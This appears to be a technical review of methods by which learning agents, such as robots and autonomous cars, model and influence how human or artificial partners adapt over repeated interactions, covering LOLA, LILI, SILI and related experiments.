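# Learning how a partner adapts from interaction data instead of assuming an update rule

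## Why an agent needs a model of how its partner adapts

People and learning programs change their behaviour in response to the machines they deal with. A machine that meets the same driver, operator or rival program many times therefore faces behaviour that changes over time, partly because of the machine's own actions. Researchers in robotics and multi-agent machine learning look for ways to predict these changes and plan around them. The robot or program under design is the *agent* (many papers call it the ego agent). The person or other learner is the *partner*, whether the two cooperate or compete. The field has no settled name. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) note in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, a review of 77 studies, that writers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably.

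*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes an autonomous car that learns from experience how to slow down the human drivers around it, so that they approach traffic jams and road works safely. One morning it brakes although the road ahead is clear, and the driver behind, who has never met such a car, cautiously brakes too. The next morning, the same driver overtakes the car at once. The car had learned that braking slows the traffic behind it, but this was true only on the first day.

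The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The *state* is the situation at one moment, which here means the position and speed of both cars. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as braking or steering. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number defined by the designer. In this example, the reward might be higher the closer the traffic comes to a safe speed. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards that a policy collects over time, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. Learning means searching for a policy with a high expected return. One encounter between the two cars, from start to finish, is an *interaction*. A shared commute is a *repeated interaction*, in which the cars start from similar positions each morning but the driver remembers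 the previous day.

The driver's memory breaks the learned policy. A standard learning algorithm estimates what tends to follow each action in each state, so it treats the driver's reactions as though they were a property of the road. Once the driver has changed, the same braking in the same state has a different result, and nothing in the state explains the difference. More records of the old behaviour reduce the uncertainty of the estimate without correcting it. Retraining on new records helps, but the driver is responding to the car, so each new policy can prompt a new response that makes the policy out of date again.

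Xie and colleagues tested how much a model of the partner's adaptation helps in a game of air hockey between two robot arms. The agent blocked shots from a striker that the researchers had programmed to aim away from the spot where the agent last blocked. A standard algorithm with no model of the striker (soft actor-critic) ended up guarding one half of the table and stopped 44% of the final 100 shots. Moving at random stopped 18%. An agent that learned how the striker changed its aim stopped 91%. The gap is probably this wide because the striker was so regular, and people are less predictable.

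Human drivers do gradually depart from a car's predictions, though. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) put people on simulated roads with an autonomous car that was rewarded for slowing them down. The car treated every encounter as a new game in which it moved first and the driver responded to maximize their own score. Each participant met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants, who chose from a menu whether to yield or pass, passed significantly more often by the end, except at the roundabout, perhaps because hardly anyone had yielded there to begin with. The 10 who used a wheel and pedals drove farther in their last encounters than in their first. Practice is an unlikely explanation, since these drivers had first trained without the autonomous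 car until they consistently reached expert scores. Only points were at stake, and drivers on a real road may keep yielding for longer, but in this study the car's fixed prediction was out of date within 36 encounters.

### Reacting, predicting and influencing

*Reacting* means adjusting to what the partner is doing now. For example, the car detects the driver pulling out and stops relying on its brakes. *Predicting* means working out, before the next meeting, how the last one changed the partner. After braking for no reason on Monday, the car forecasts that the driver will overtake on Tuesday and plans for it. *Influencing* means choosing Monday's action for its effect on how the driver behaves on Tuesday. The car might brake gently, and only with good cause, for a week, so that the driver comes to trust and follow it. The car can then slow the driver when road works appear.

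*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) sorts algorithms by how they handle a partner who changes. Some ignore the change, and some forget old observations and relearn from recent ones. Others prepare for one particular kind of partner, model the partner from its behaviour, or include the partner's own reasoning about the agent. These are ways of coping with change, but to influence a partner, an agent also needs a model of how its own actions affect the partner's next change.

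Sagheb and colleagues formally define a robot's policy as influential if it has a higher expected total reward than the robot's initial policy and the person facing it follows a different policy from their baseline one. A car that changes how people drive by unnerving them, but earns no more reward by doing so, is not influential under this definition. The definition does not require the change to suit the driver. In the simulated-road study, the car gained exactly when participants lost progress.

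The air hockey game separates prediction from influence because the agent earned a bonus for blocking shots on the left. Xie and colleagues trained one version to predict the striker but maximise only the current interaction's reward, and the shots stayed evenly spread across left, middle and right. A version that maximised reward across interactions drew 41% of the shots to the left. The most any agent could have drawn was about half, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row. Average reward rose modestly, from 1.0 to 1.15 per interaction. A long planning horizon was enough to make the agent steer the striker, without a separate reward for doing so.

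### Writing the update rule down in advance

To predict or influence a partner, an agent needs an *update rule*, which describes how the partner's behaviour changes in response to experience. In an *explicit learning-rule model*, the designer writes this rule beforehand and fits at most a few of its parameters.

The commonest such rule in multi-agent learning is gradient ascent. Let $\phi_A$ and $\phi_P$ be the numbers that fix the agent's and the partner's policies (for a driver, say, the probability of yielding in each situation), and let $V_P(\phi_A,\phi_P)$ be the partner's expected return when those two policies meet. A gradient learner moves to

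$$\phi_P' = \phi_P + \eta\,\nabla_{\phi_P} V_P(\phi_A,\phi_P).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\phi_P}V_P$ is the direction in which small changes to the partner's policy raise its return fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. The partner follows this gradient as if the agent's policy were fixed, so the literature calls it a naive learner. To predict the partner's step, the agent needs to know the partner's current policy, return function and step size.

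People also revise what they believe, and the same mathematics can describe that. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, work with a person's *internal model*, written $\theta_H$: the person's current estimate of something with a known meaning, such as a robot's inertia. One of their simulated people takes a gradient step on $\theta_H$ after each observation, in the direction that makes the observation more probable. Another is a Bayesian learner, who holds a degree of belief $b(\theta_H)$ in every possible value and updates all of them:

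$$b'(\theta_H) \;\propto\; P(u \mid x,\theta_H)\; b(\theta_H).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action that the person observes, and $P(u\mid x,\theta_H)$ is the probability of that action if $\theta_H$ were true. The symbol $\propto$ means that the new beliefs must be rescaled to add up to one.

The commuting driver's belief can change quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the driver is 80% sure that the car is careful and 20% sure that it is erratic. On a clear road, a careful car would brake one time in twenty and an erratic one half the time. After one unexplained stop, multiplying each starting belief by the chance of braking gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for careful and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for erratic, so belief in a careful car falls to 0.04 / 0.14, or about 29%. An agent could easily forecast the overtaking manoeuvre with these figures, but they are hard to obtain.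 It would need the driver's list of hypotheses, the starting beliefs, the driver's own sense of how each kind of car behaves, and a rule for turning belief into driving.

Tian and colleagues list earlier robotics work that assumed Bayesian updating for goals and preferences, a linear Gaussian system for trust, and gradient steps for learning rewards. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes an update rule. Its robot helper assumes that a person chose an action while anticipating how a simpler robot would update its beliefs, and then revises its own belief by Bayes' rule.

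Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned an assumed rule into a means of influence. Their method, LOLA, is the best-known early example of *opponent shaping*: acting so as to steer how another learning agent updates its policy. A LOLA agent does not maximise its return against the partner as it is now. It maximises its return against the partner one gradient step later:

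$$\max_{\phi_A}\; V_A(\phi_A,\;\phi_P+\Delta\phi_P), \qquad \Delta\phi_P=\eta\,\nabla_{\phi_P}V_P(\phi_A,\phi_P).$$

The agent's own policy $\phi_A$ appears inside $\Delta\phi_P$, so by changing its policy the agent changes the step that the partner will take. For small steps the agent's update becomes

$$\phi_A' = \phi_A + \delta\,\nabla_{\phi_A}V_A + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\phi_P}V_A\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\phi_A}\nabla_{\phi_P}V_P ,$$

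where $\delta$ is the agent's own step size. Without the last term this would be naive learning. The last term combines how much the agent gains when the partner's policy shifts with how far the agent's policy can redirect that shift. Foerster and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Zhang and Lesser, whose agents also anticipated the partner's step but then played the best reply to it, taking the step as given. In the terms used for the car, Zhang and Lesser predict and LOLA influences.

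The difference between naive and LOLA learners matters in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Each player scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Two naive learners with exact gradients averaged −1.98, while two LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The LOLA pair played tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive pair.

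Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) assume a much cruder rule for a human partner in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*. Under this rule, called *bounded-memory adaptation*, the person looks back over the last $k$ steps, identifies the plan that the robot has mostly followed, and switches to it with probability $\alpha$. Otherwise, they keep to their own plan. When the two carry a table through a door, for example, the plans differ in whether the robot faces the door. The designer supplies the plans and $k$, and the robot estimates only $\alpha$ during the task.

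LOLA requires far more information, since its basic form uses the partner's actual policy parameters as well as the partner's returns. When Foerster and colleagues instead estimated the parameters from the partner's observed actions, performance dropped. In a game where cooperation means picking up coins of one's own colour, agents did so about 80% of the time with the true parameters and about 60% with estimates. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* identifies a problem that better estimation cannot remove. Two sets of parameters can produce identical behaviour but lead to different updates, so behaviour alone does not determine what the partner will do next. LOLA also assumes a step size for the partner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this may differ from the real one. It also notes an inconsistency when two LOLA agents meet, since each wrongly treats the other as a naive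 learner. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, add that such methods anticipate only the partner's next few learning steps. When the partner is a human driver, nobody can read the policy parameters at all.

### Fitting the rule to data

The alternative is to leave the form of the rule open. The designer records many interactions and fits a function

$$c' = f_w(c,\tau),$$

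where $c$ summarises the partner's present condition, $\tau$ is the record of the latest interaction and $w$ stands for the adjustable weights, usually those of a neural network. Training changes $w$ until the predicted $c'$ accounts for what partners went on to do. Xie and colleagues let $c$ be a latent strategy, a short vector that nobody observes and that the agent infers from experience. Tian and colleagues let it be the internal model $\theta_H$. Their reason for leaving the rule open is psychological: people may follow gradients, ignore part of an observation when there is too much to take in, or over- and underestimate systematically, and no single textbook rule covers all of that.

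A fitted function still rests on decisions that the data did not make.

The designer decides what counts as the partner's state. If $\theta_H$ stands for an estimate of inertia, the model can represent the operator's boredom or fatigue only as a change in that estimate. Tian and colleagues never observe $\theta_H$ directly, so they also need to link it to behaviour. They assume that people act nearly optimally given their current estimate, and they approximate the physics as linear and the person's reward as quadratic to keep the computation feasible. Xie and colleagues don't prescribe a meaning for their vector, but they still chose its length (eight numbers) and assumed that it stays constant within an interaction.

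Models of how a partner adapts also differ in how much history they use. The basic predictor of Xie and colleagues uses only the preceding interaction. A driver who tolerates three pointless stops before overtaking would be hard to predict from the last stop alone. The researchers report, however, that their approach can also handle strategies that depend on several earlier interactions. The function that Tian and colleagues fit can use everything since the start of a session.

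What the function learns also depends on whose behaviour it is fitted to. For their study with a real robot arm, Tian and colleagues fitted it to 12 people aged 18 to 34, all with technical backgrounds. In the air hockey game, the training partner was a robot that followed a hand-written rule. Success there shows that the method can recover that kind of rule from experience, but not that it can recover how a person adapts.

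The choice between assuming an update rule and learning one is a matter of degree. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) orders three ways of building a driving agent by how much structure each imposes. The least structured agent learns its own policy with no model of the human driver. The second fits a neural network to the driver's actions. The most structured assumes that the driver maximises a reward function and learns only the weights. The paper models how a driver responds to a manoeuvre, not how the driver's habits change from one day to the next, but update rules can be ordered in a similar way.

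| Approach | What the designer fixes | What the agent estimates from data |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA with full access (Foerster and colleagues) | Gradient rule, step size, access to the partner's parameters and returns | Nothing about the partner's rule |
| LOLA with an inferred policy (Foerster and colleagues) | Gradient rule, step size, access to the partner's returns | The partner's current parameters |
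| Bounded-memory adaptation (Nikolaidis and colleagues) | The possible plans, memory length, switching as the only kind of change | The probability of switching |
| Learned update of an internal model (Tian and colleagues) | The meaning of the internal model, near-optimal action given it | The starting estimate and the update function |
| Learned dynamics of a latent strategy (Xie and colleagues) | The vector's length, a constant strategy within each interaction | The strategy and how it changes |
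| Model-free opponent shaping (Lu and colleagues) | The learners to train against | A policy for steering them, with no separate model of their learning |

An agent that ignores adaptation, for example by including only current positions and speeds in its state, in effect assumes an update rule under which its partner never changes. For repeated interaction, this is one of the strongest assumptions it could make.

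### Four criteria for comparing the approaches

- *Flexibility* is the range of ways of adapting that a model can represent without the designer rewriting it.
- *Interpretability* is how readily a person can see from the model what it attributes to the partner and why its prediction changed.
- *Data cost* is the number and kind of interactions that the model needs before its predictions are good enough to plan with.
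- *Safety-checkability* is how far someone can establish, before deployment, that an agent planning with the model will not push its partner into harmful behaviour or situations.

Flexibility generally increases down the table, but the other criteria may not follow the same order. When a neural network updates an estimate of a robot's inertia, its update rule is hard to understand, but an engineer can still compare the estimate with the true inertia, which isn't possible with a latent vector. A gradient rule is easy to understand, but a safety argument that relies on it fails if the partner learns in some other way.

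## Inferring a partner's hidden strategy and predicting the next one

A designer who models a partner with a latent strategy does not have to specify in advance what the partner wants, believes or notices. The latent strategy $z^i$ is a vector of a few numbers that represents the partner's policy during interaction $i$. It must capture everything about the partner that affects the agent but can omit the rest. This means that, given $z^i$, the state and the agent's action, no other fact about the partner would improve a prediction of the next state or the reward.

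An action is a single move, such as one turn of the steering wheel, and a driver with one strategy takes many actions as the traffic changes. A full policy covers the driver's behaviour in every situation, including those without the autonomous car. Two drivers who treat motorcycles differently but respond to the autonomous car in the same way have different policies, yet the same $z$ can represent both.

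Goals are easier to confuse with strategies because the two are often the same in simple experiments. If a partner picks one of three objects and the agent has to reach for the same one, the choice of object is the strategy. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which the goal and strategy differ. A speaker knows which of three landmarks a listener should go to and sends a message indicating which one. The landmark is the goal, and the speaker's strategy is the code that pairs messages with landmarks. The landmark can change while the code stays the same, and a listener who has worked out the code can find any landmark.

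A partner's belief about the agent affects the agent only through the partner's strategy. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) models the two separately for drivers who repeatedly negotiate a lane merge with an autonomous car. The belief is a number between 0 (the car is assertive) and 1 (the car is defensive), and it changes gradually over many encounters. The strategy is a set of weights on competing aims, such as making progress and avoiding a collision, and it can change within moments. A driver who comes to think that the car always gives way will put more weight on progress. Mun and colleagues specified by hand how both change. The methods below learn from data how the strategy changes and have no separate variable for belief, so they capture what the partner believes only to the extent that $z$ reflects it.

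### A decision problem with a hidden parameter

The mathematics comes from a problem that does not involve a partner. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) considers an agent that has swung several bats and now picks up a new one. The agent does not know the new bat's length or weight, but bats differ in only a few such ways, so it should not have to relearn how to swing from scratch.

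A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris made the transition function also depend on a hidden parameter. Each new bat has its own randomly drawn value, which stays the same for the whole task, and the agent knows when it has a new bat. In general models of decisions with hidden information, the hidden part can change at any step. Keeping it fixed makes inference much easier, because every step of a swing is evidence about the same few numbers. Once the agent has worked them out, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process that standard algorithms can solve.

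Xie and colleagues use the hidden parameter to describe the partner instead of the bat. Each interaction is a separate decision process that lasts $H$ time steps, and its hidden parameter $z^i$ is the partner's current strategy, one of the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of possible latent strategies. Both the probability $\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a,z^i)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$ and the reward $R(s,z^i)$ depend on this strategy. For example, if the driver's strategy is to avoid the autonomous car, braking has a different effect on where the two cars end up and no longer earns the reward for slowing the traffic.

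Bats arrive in no particular order, but a driver's strategy on Tuesday has something to do with Monday. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, took a step towards this with a method called LILAC, which lets the hidden parameter drift according to $z^{i+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid z^i)$. Weather behaves like this: a clear sky makes rain in the next moment unlikely, and nothing that the agent does alters the odds. For partners, Xie and colleagues added the agent's own record of the interaction:

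$$z^{i+1}\sim f(\cdot\mid z^i,\tau^i),\qquad \tau^i=\{(s_1,a_1,r_1),\dots,(s_H,a_H,r_H)\}.$$

The function $f$ is the strategy dynamics, and $\tau^i$ lists the states, actions and rewards the agent experienced. The partner's next strategy depends partly on the agent's behaviour, so the agent can influence it. If the strategy drifted independently of the agent, the agent could at best forecast it.

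The assumption that $z$ stays constant within an interaction suits a striker who picks a target and shoots, but it suits long shared tasks less well. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) drops this assumption for a cooking game in which two players share three stations under time pressure and may change their approach several times in a round. Its agent, TALENTS, groups the strategies of its training partners into clusters and checks at every step how well each cluster predicted the partner's latest action. An update rule called fixed share shifts the agent's confidence towards the clusters that predict well, while keeping some confidence in the others so that the agent can switch quickly. TALENTS does not learn how its own behaviour changes the partner's next strategy, so it cannot plan to influence the partner.

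### How LILI learns strategies that it never observes

Xie and colleagues used LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent) to stop 91% of the shots in the air hockey game. The method trains several neural networks together.

The *encoder* reads the record of one interaction and outputs a vector, $z^{i+1}=\mathcal{E}(\tau^i)$, which is the agent's prediction of the partner's strategy next time. The *decoder* takes that vector, together with a state and an action from the next interaction, and outputs a probability distribution over the state and the reward that followed. Training adjusts the weights $w$ of both networks to make what actually happened as probable as possible:

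$$\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=2}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log p_{w}\big(s^i_{t+1},\,r^i_t\;\big|\;s^i_t,\,a^i_t,\,\tau^{i-1}\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded interactions. The decoder has no access to the earlier interaction $\tau^{i-1}$ except through the vector. The encoder can therefore only lower the decoder's errors by packing into eight numbers whatever the last interaction implied about the partner's behaviour in this one.

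Nobody has to label the strategies, because each prediction can be checked against the next interaction. If the encoder's vector for Tuesday leads the decoder to expect the driver to follow, but the driver overtakes, the recorded states and rewards show the error, and training corrects both networks. This works only to the extent that the partner's strategy affects the agent's own states and rewards. If two strategies had the same effects throughout training, the encoder would have no basis for distinguishing them in $z$, and the agent would be unprepared if their effects later differed. Without labels, the vector's eight numbers also have no names, which makes a learned strategy hard to interpret.

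The choice of what to predict also affects what data the agent needs. The decoder in TALENTS predicts the partner's next few actions, so the agent must be able to observe them, whereas LILI can work from rewards alone.

$f$ depends on both the partner's current strategy and the latest interaction, but the encoder reads only the interaction. Xie and colleagues justify this by noting that an interaction often reveals the partner's strategy. In one of their games, the agent has to reach a hidden target on a circle, and its reward at each moment is minus its distance from the target. A single distance places the target somewhere on a ring around the agent. Distances from several points along a curved path leave only one possible position, so the interaction is enough to identify the target's position, which is the partner's current strategy.

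An interaction that ends too early may not reveal enough about the partner's strategy. In CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, the agent had to pass a car that tried to block the lane the agent had used last time, and a collision ended the interaction early. During training, the agent learned that the safe lane alternated, but after a collision it often lost track of which lane was safe next and failed many times in a row. It eventually learned to pass every time.

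The remaining networks choose the actions. LILI uses soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm that was also the baseline in air hockey. The *actor* is the policy $\pi(a\mid s,z^i)$, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Both receive $z^i$ alongside the state, so the agent can brake firmly with a driver who tends to follow and gently with one who tends to overtake. LILI also uses the critic's errors to adjust the encoder, which pushes $z$ towards information that helps the agent choose well.

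Each round of learning goes as follows:

1. The agent plays interaction $i$ with the policy $\pi(a\mid s,z^i)$. For the first interaction, $z^1$ is a vector of zeros.
2. It stores the record $\tau^i$ with all the earlier ones.
3. It repeatedly draws pairs of consecutive interactions from this store and updates the critic, the actor, the encoder and the decoder.
4. The encoder reads $\tau^i$ and outputs $z^{i+1}$ for the next interaction.

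The agent thus learns while it plays, which takes thousands of interactions in some tasks. A later variant learns from recordings of people instead.

### Why influence needs no special reward

LILI trains the policy to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}R(s_t,z^i)\Big],$$

where the inner sum is the reward from one interaction, the outer sum runs over all interactions, and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that makes later interactions count for less. Tomorrow's reward depends on $z^{i+1}$. That depends on $\tau^i$, which in turn depends on what the agent does today. An action that costs a little today can therefore raise the total if it leads the partner to a better strategy.

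For example, suppose the commuting car earns 10 points today by braking hard, but the driver avoids it from then on and it earns 2 points on each later day. Braking gently earns 6 points today and on every later day. If today's points have full weight and each later day's weight is $\gamma$ times the previous day's, hard braking is worth $10+2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and gentle braking is worth $6/(1-\gamma)$. The two are equal at $\gamma=0.5$. At any higher $\gamma$, gentle braking is worth more, so a learning algorithm that maximises the total will favour keeping the driver's trust, even though the reward has no term for trust.

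LOLA also steers its partner without a bonus for doing so, but it calculates its effect on the partner's learning from an assumed gradient step. LILI's critic instead learns from experience that some ways of ending an interaction tend to be followed by more rewarding interactions. Without $z$, this would be much harder to learn, because the same ending would seem to bring good and bad results at random.

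A long horizon leads an agent to influence its partner only if the partner responds to the agent and some of the partner's strategies are better for the agent than others. Three of the five tasks in the study do not meet the second condition. In a lunar landing game, the landing pad alternates between two places whatever the agent does. In two driving tasks, the other car moves into the lane that the agent last used, and all lanes are equally good. For these three tasks, Xie and colleagues treat LILI and its greedy version, which maximises only the current interaction's reward, as the same method. All of the study's evidence for influence comes from the other two tasks, the circle and air hockey.

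### Trapping a target on a circle

In the circle game, a target sits on the rim of a circle, and the agent has 50 time steps to get near it without ever seeing it. Before the next interaction, the target moves 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees) along the rim, clockwise if the agent finished inside the circle and anticlockwise if it finished outside. The agent always starts from the same point, away from the centre, so it can reach some parts of the rim sooner than others.

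Soft actor-critic without a latent strategy learns to go to the centre, which is equally far from every point on the rim. The greedy version of LILI predicts where the target will be and goes straight there. Since the target lies exactly on the rim, a tiny error determines whether the agent finishes inside or outside, and the greedy objective favours neither. If the target drifts round to the far side, the agent follows it.

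The full version of LILI learns to alternate between stopping slightly short in one interaction and going slightly too far in the next. The target then moves one step clockwise and one step back, so it stays near the agent's starting point. If the target begins on the far side, the agent can bring it closer by finishing on the same side of the rim about 16 times in a row.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the agent starts halfway between the centre and the top, as in a version of the game that *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) later used. The target is 0.5 away when it is at the top, 1.5 away at the bottom, and about 1.06 away on average over the whole rim. If it alternates between the top and the next position along, it is 0.50 or 0.52 away. The agent then starts at about half the average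 distance from the target, and the only drawback is that it narrowly misses the target at the end of each interaction.

LILI's final average reward was −0.72, where zero would be perfect. An agent told the target's position scored −0.54, and soft actor-critic scored −5.05.

LILAC, which models drift but not the partner's response, also went to the centre. This is only weak evidence that the missing input $\tau$ made the difference, because a forecaster that knew only the target's last position would still be within one step of the right place and should do far better than going to the centre. LILAC also failed to beat soft actor-critic in the lunar landing game, where its assumptions hold exactly. Xie and colleagues suspect a problem with how LILAC trains its encoder, which may also have hurt its performance on the circle.

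LILI performed fairly well when the researchers added noise to the target's movements. With random variation as large as the average step, its reward fell to about −1.7, still much better than soft actor-critic's. It did less well when the target had a long memory, which the researchers tested by having the target respond to where the agent had finished in the majority of the last $N$ interactions. The encoder read all $N$ records.

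| Interactions that the target responds to | LILI's final average reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.72 |
| 3 | −0.90 |
| 5 | −1.74 |
| 7 | −3.23 |
| 9 | −3.05 |
| 11 | −4.49 |

Soft actor-critic scored −5.16 in this test, so most of LILI's advantage was gone by the time the target's memory reached 11 interactions. Xie and colleagues expect $N$ to be small for people, whose memory and attention are limited, but they did not test this.

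Trust that builds up over weeks of commuting could be a problem for the same reason. The new strategy depends on the old one through $f$, but the encoder can track slowly growing trust only if it shows in the few interactions the encoder takes as input.

### From a robot striker to a human one

In the air hockey game, the agent could see how far the puck had come towards it but not where the striker was aiming. The striker could aim left, middle or right, and it chose its next aim based on its last one and on which side of the agent the puck had ended up. If the puck was to the agent's left, the striker switched from left to middle or from middle to left. An agent that always blocked from slightly to the right of the puck could therefore keep the striker switching between left and middle, which is the pattern Xie and colleagues observed. This explains how the agent could draw 41% of the shots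 to the left, where blocks earned it a bonus.

The researchers then tried a human opponent, an expert who had 10 minutes to practise. The greedy version of LILI blocked 29 of 40 shots, and soft actor-critic blocked 18. The gap is probably too large to be luck, but all the shots came from one person. According to the Stanford AI Lab, this person followed the same pattern as the robot striker, with less accurate aim. The test therefore shows that a learned prediction can still work when a person's shots are imprecise, but not that LILI can learn how a person adapts when they choose their own strategy.

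The full version, which influences its opponent, was too brittle to play against people. It had learned to block the puck with the edges of its paddle, so it missed when a human shot went slightly astray. Xie and colleagues do not say why it had learned this, but the striker's rule suggests a reason. The agent steered the striker by standing off-centre, which may also have led it to block with the paddle's edges, since the robot's regular shots gave it little need for a margin of error. The greedy version had nothing to gain from standing off-centre.

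The study did not test LILI's influence over people. The team had planned to test it with at least 10 participants, but pandemic restrictions kept them out of the laboratory until mid-June. They expected training against a noisier robot would fix the brittleness.

### Rewarding a partner's stability

Even with a correct model of how a partner changes, an agent has to estimate the partner's current strategy, predict the next one and know a good response to each. Wang and colleagues propose simplifying the problem by influencing the partner to stop changing. In their beach volleyball example, one player can take a clear step back each time the ball falls between the two, and the other soon learns to go for the ball.

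Their method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), keeps LILI's encoder and decoder and changes the reward:

$$R_{\text{total}}=(1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}}+\beta\,R_{\text{stable}},\qquad R_{\text{stable}}=-d(z^{i},z^{i-1}).$$

$d$ measures the distance between the partner's last two predicted strategies, and $\beta$ sets the weight on stability. The policy receives both strategies as inputs because detecting a change in the partner requires comparing them.

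Distances between learned vectors were a noisy signal in several tasks, so Wang and colleagues mostly used an encoder that assigns each interaction to one of a fixed number of categories. The stability reward is 0 if the category stays the same and −1 if it changes. An encoder that put every interaction in one category would always earn the full stability reward, but the decoder could then no longer predict the task rewards, so training to predict those rewards discourages this.

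With categories, the formula makes preventing a change worth $\beta/(1-\beta)$ points of task reward per time step. At $\beta=0.5$, the value used in the main experiments, the agent should accept a loss of up to 1 point per step to keep the partner's strategy the same. At $\beta=0.8$, it should accept a loss of up to 4 points per step.

Wang and colleagues tested SILI in seven simulated tasks, all with partners that followed hand-written rules. In one version of the circle game, the target stays put if the agent finishes outside the circle and jumps to the next position if the agent finishes inside. SILI learned to finish just outside. In a driving task, if the agent passes the slower car ahead on the left early enough, that car moves right next time. Otherwise, it cuts into the lane the agent last used. SILI was the only method that learned to avoid every collision. Across the tasks, it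 did about as well as an agent told the partner's strategy, and it clearly beat LILI.

LILI did not discover the benefits of a stable partner by itself, although it maximises reward over many interactions and could in principle have done so. The speaker-listener game suggests why. The speaker keeps the same code if the listener makes a detour to pass close by, and otherwise changes it half the time. The detour reduces reward immediately, but a stable code doesn't help until the listener has learned it. SILI began making the detour after about 250 interactions and kept doing so. LILI started at around interaction 1,250, lost reward and stopped. SILI also did better than the agent that was told the speaker's code, because that agent still had to learn what each code meant while the codes kept changing.

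When the researchers varied $\beta$, the weight on stability, in a circle game with three positions, the task reward was highest when $\beta$ was between 0.4 and 0.8. At lower values the agent did not learn to hold the target still, and at much higher values it held the target still but neglected to reach it. The researchers suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it over time, so that the agent first steadies its partner and then learns the task.

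### When a steady partner is the wrong aim

An agent cannot make some partners keep the same strategy. The air hockey striker never aims at the same place twice in a row, and the target in the original circle game moves after every interaction. LILI found a good cycle in both cases. An agent rewarded for stability would receive an unavoidable penalty at every change.

Other partners can settle, but on a strategy that is bad for the agent. Wang and colleagues give a condition under which stability should cost nothing in the long run. Let $V^*(s_1,z)$ be the highest return that the agent can get from the starting state $s_1$ against a partner who plays $z$. If the agent can hold the partner at some strategy $z^k$ with

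$$V^*(s_1,z^k)\;\ge\;V^*(s_1,z)\quad\text{for every }z\in\mathcal{Z},$$

then no other strategy would have served it better. Most of their tasks meet this condition because all the strategies are equally good. They tried one exception, a circle game in which the agent starts close to two positions where the target will not stay and farther from one where it will. SILI settled for the distant position and outperformed methods that chased the target between the nearer ones. This shows that a worse but steady strategy can be a good bargain for an agent that predicts poorly. An agent that predicted the changes well might have earned more from the nearby positions.

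The task may also require the partner to change strategy. Parekh and Losey left SILI out of their experiments with people partly for this reason. In one experiment, participants played tag against the agent and kept moving to new hiding places. A partner who is still learning the task is a harder case, since keeping their strategy stable could also keep them from improving. None of the seven simulated tasks included such a partner.

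SILI did less well in an experiment with people. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, had a robot arm push four coloured blocks towards a person, who stacked them into a tower. The robot was rewarded when the tower matched a design that only it knew, and it could influence the person only by how close it placed each block. The 18 participants worked with either SILI or the researchers' own method, RILI, for 35 towers each. SILI's rewards went up and down without settling at a high level. It often left all four blocks at about the same distance, so people had no cue about the order and built more or less at random.

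SILI may have learned to place the blocks at equal distances because it had to find one arrangement for people who followed different rules, more than because of the reward for stability. The researchers had asked some participants to build from the top down, some from the middle outwards and some from the ends inwards, so the same arrangement of blocks led to different towers. SILI, like LILI, learns a single function $f$ and applies it to everyone.

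## Partners who differ in how they adapt, or change it over time

A single function $f$ stops working when two partners respond differently to the same interaction. Parekh and Losey built a task in which this happens easily. A robot arm and a person each have the same row of five coloured blocks, and each picks one block in every interaction. The robot gets a higher reward the closer it reaches to the block the person chose, but it never observes that choice.

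If positions are numbered from −2 on the far left to 2 on the far right and the robot has just picked 2, a partner who copies the robot will pick 2 next, while one who avoids it will pick −2. If half of the training data comes from each, the function with the smallest squared error predicts 0, the middle block, which neither partner would pick. A function that outputs probabilities can give each end a 50% chance, which is right on average but doesn't help the robot decide where to reach. Knowing the partner's current strategy doesn't always distinguish them either, because both may have just picked block 2. In that case $z^i$ and $\tau^i$ are identical and only $z^{i+1}$ differs.

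The missing information is the rule that each partner follows. It helps to separate three levels at which a partner can vary:

- the *strategy* $z$, such as picking the far-right block
- the *strategy dynamics* $f$, such as copying or avoiding
- change in the dynamics themselves, as when a copier gets bored and starts avoiding the robot, or when somebody else sits down at the table

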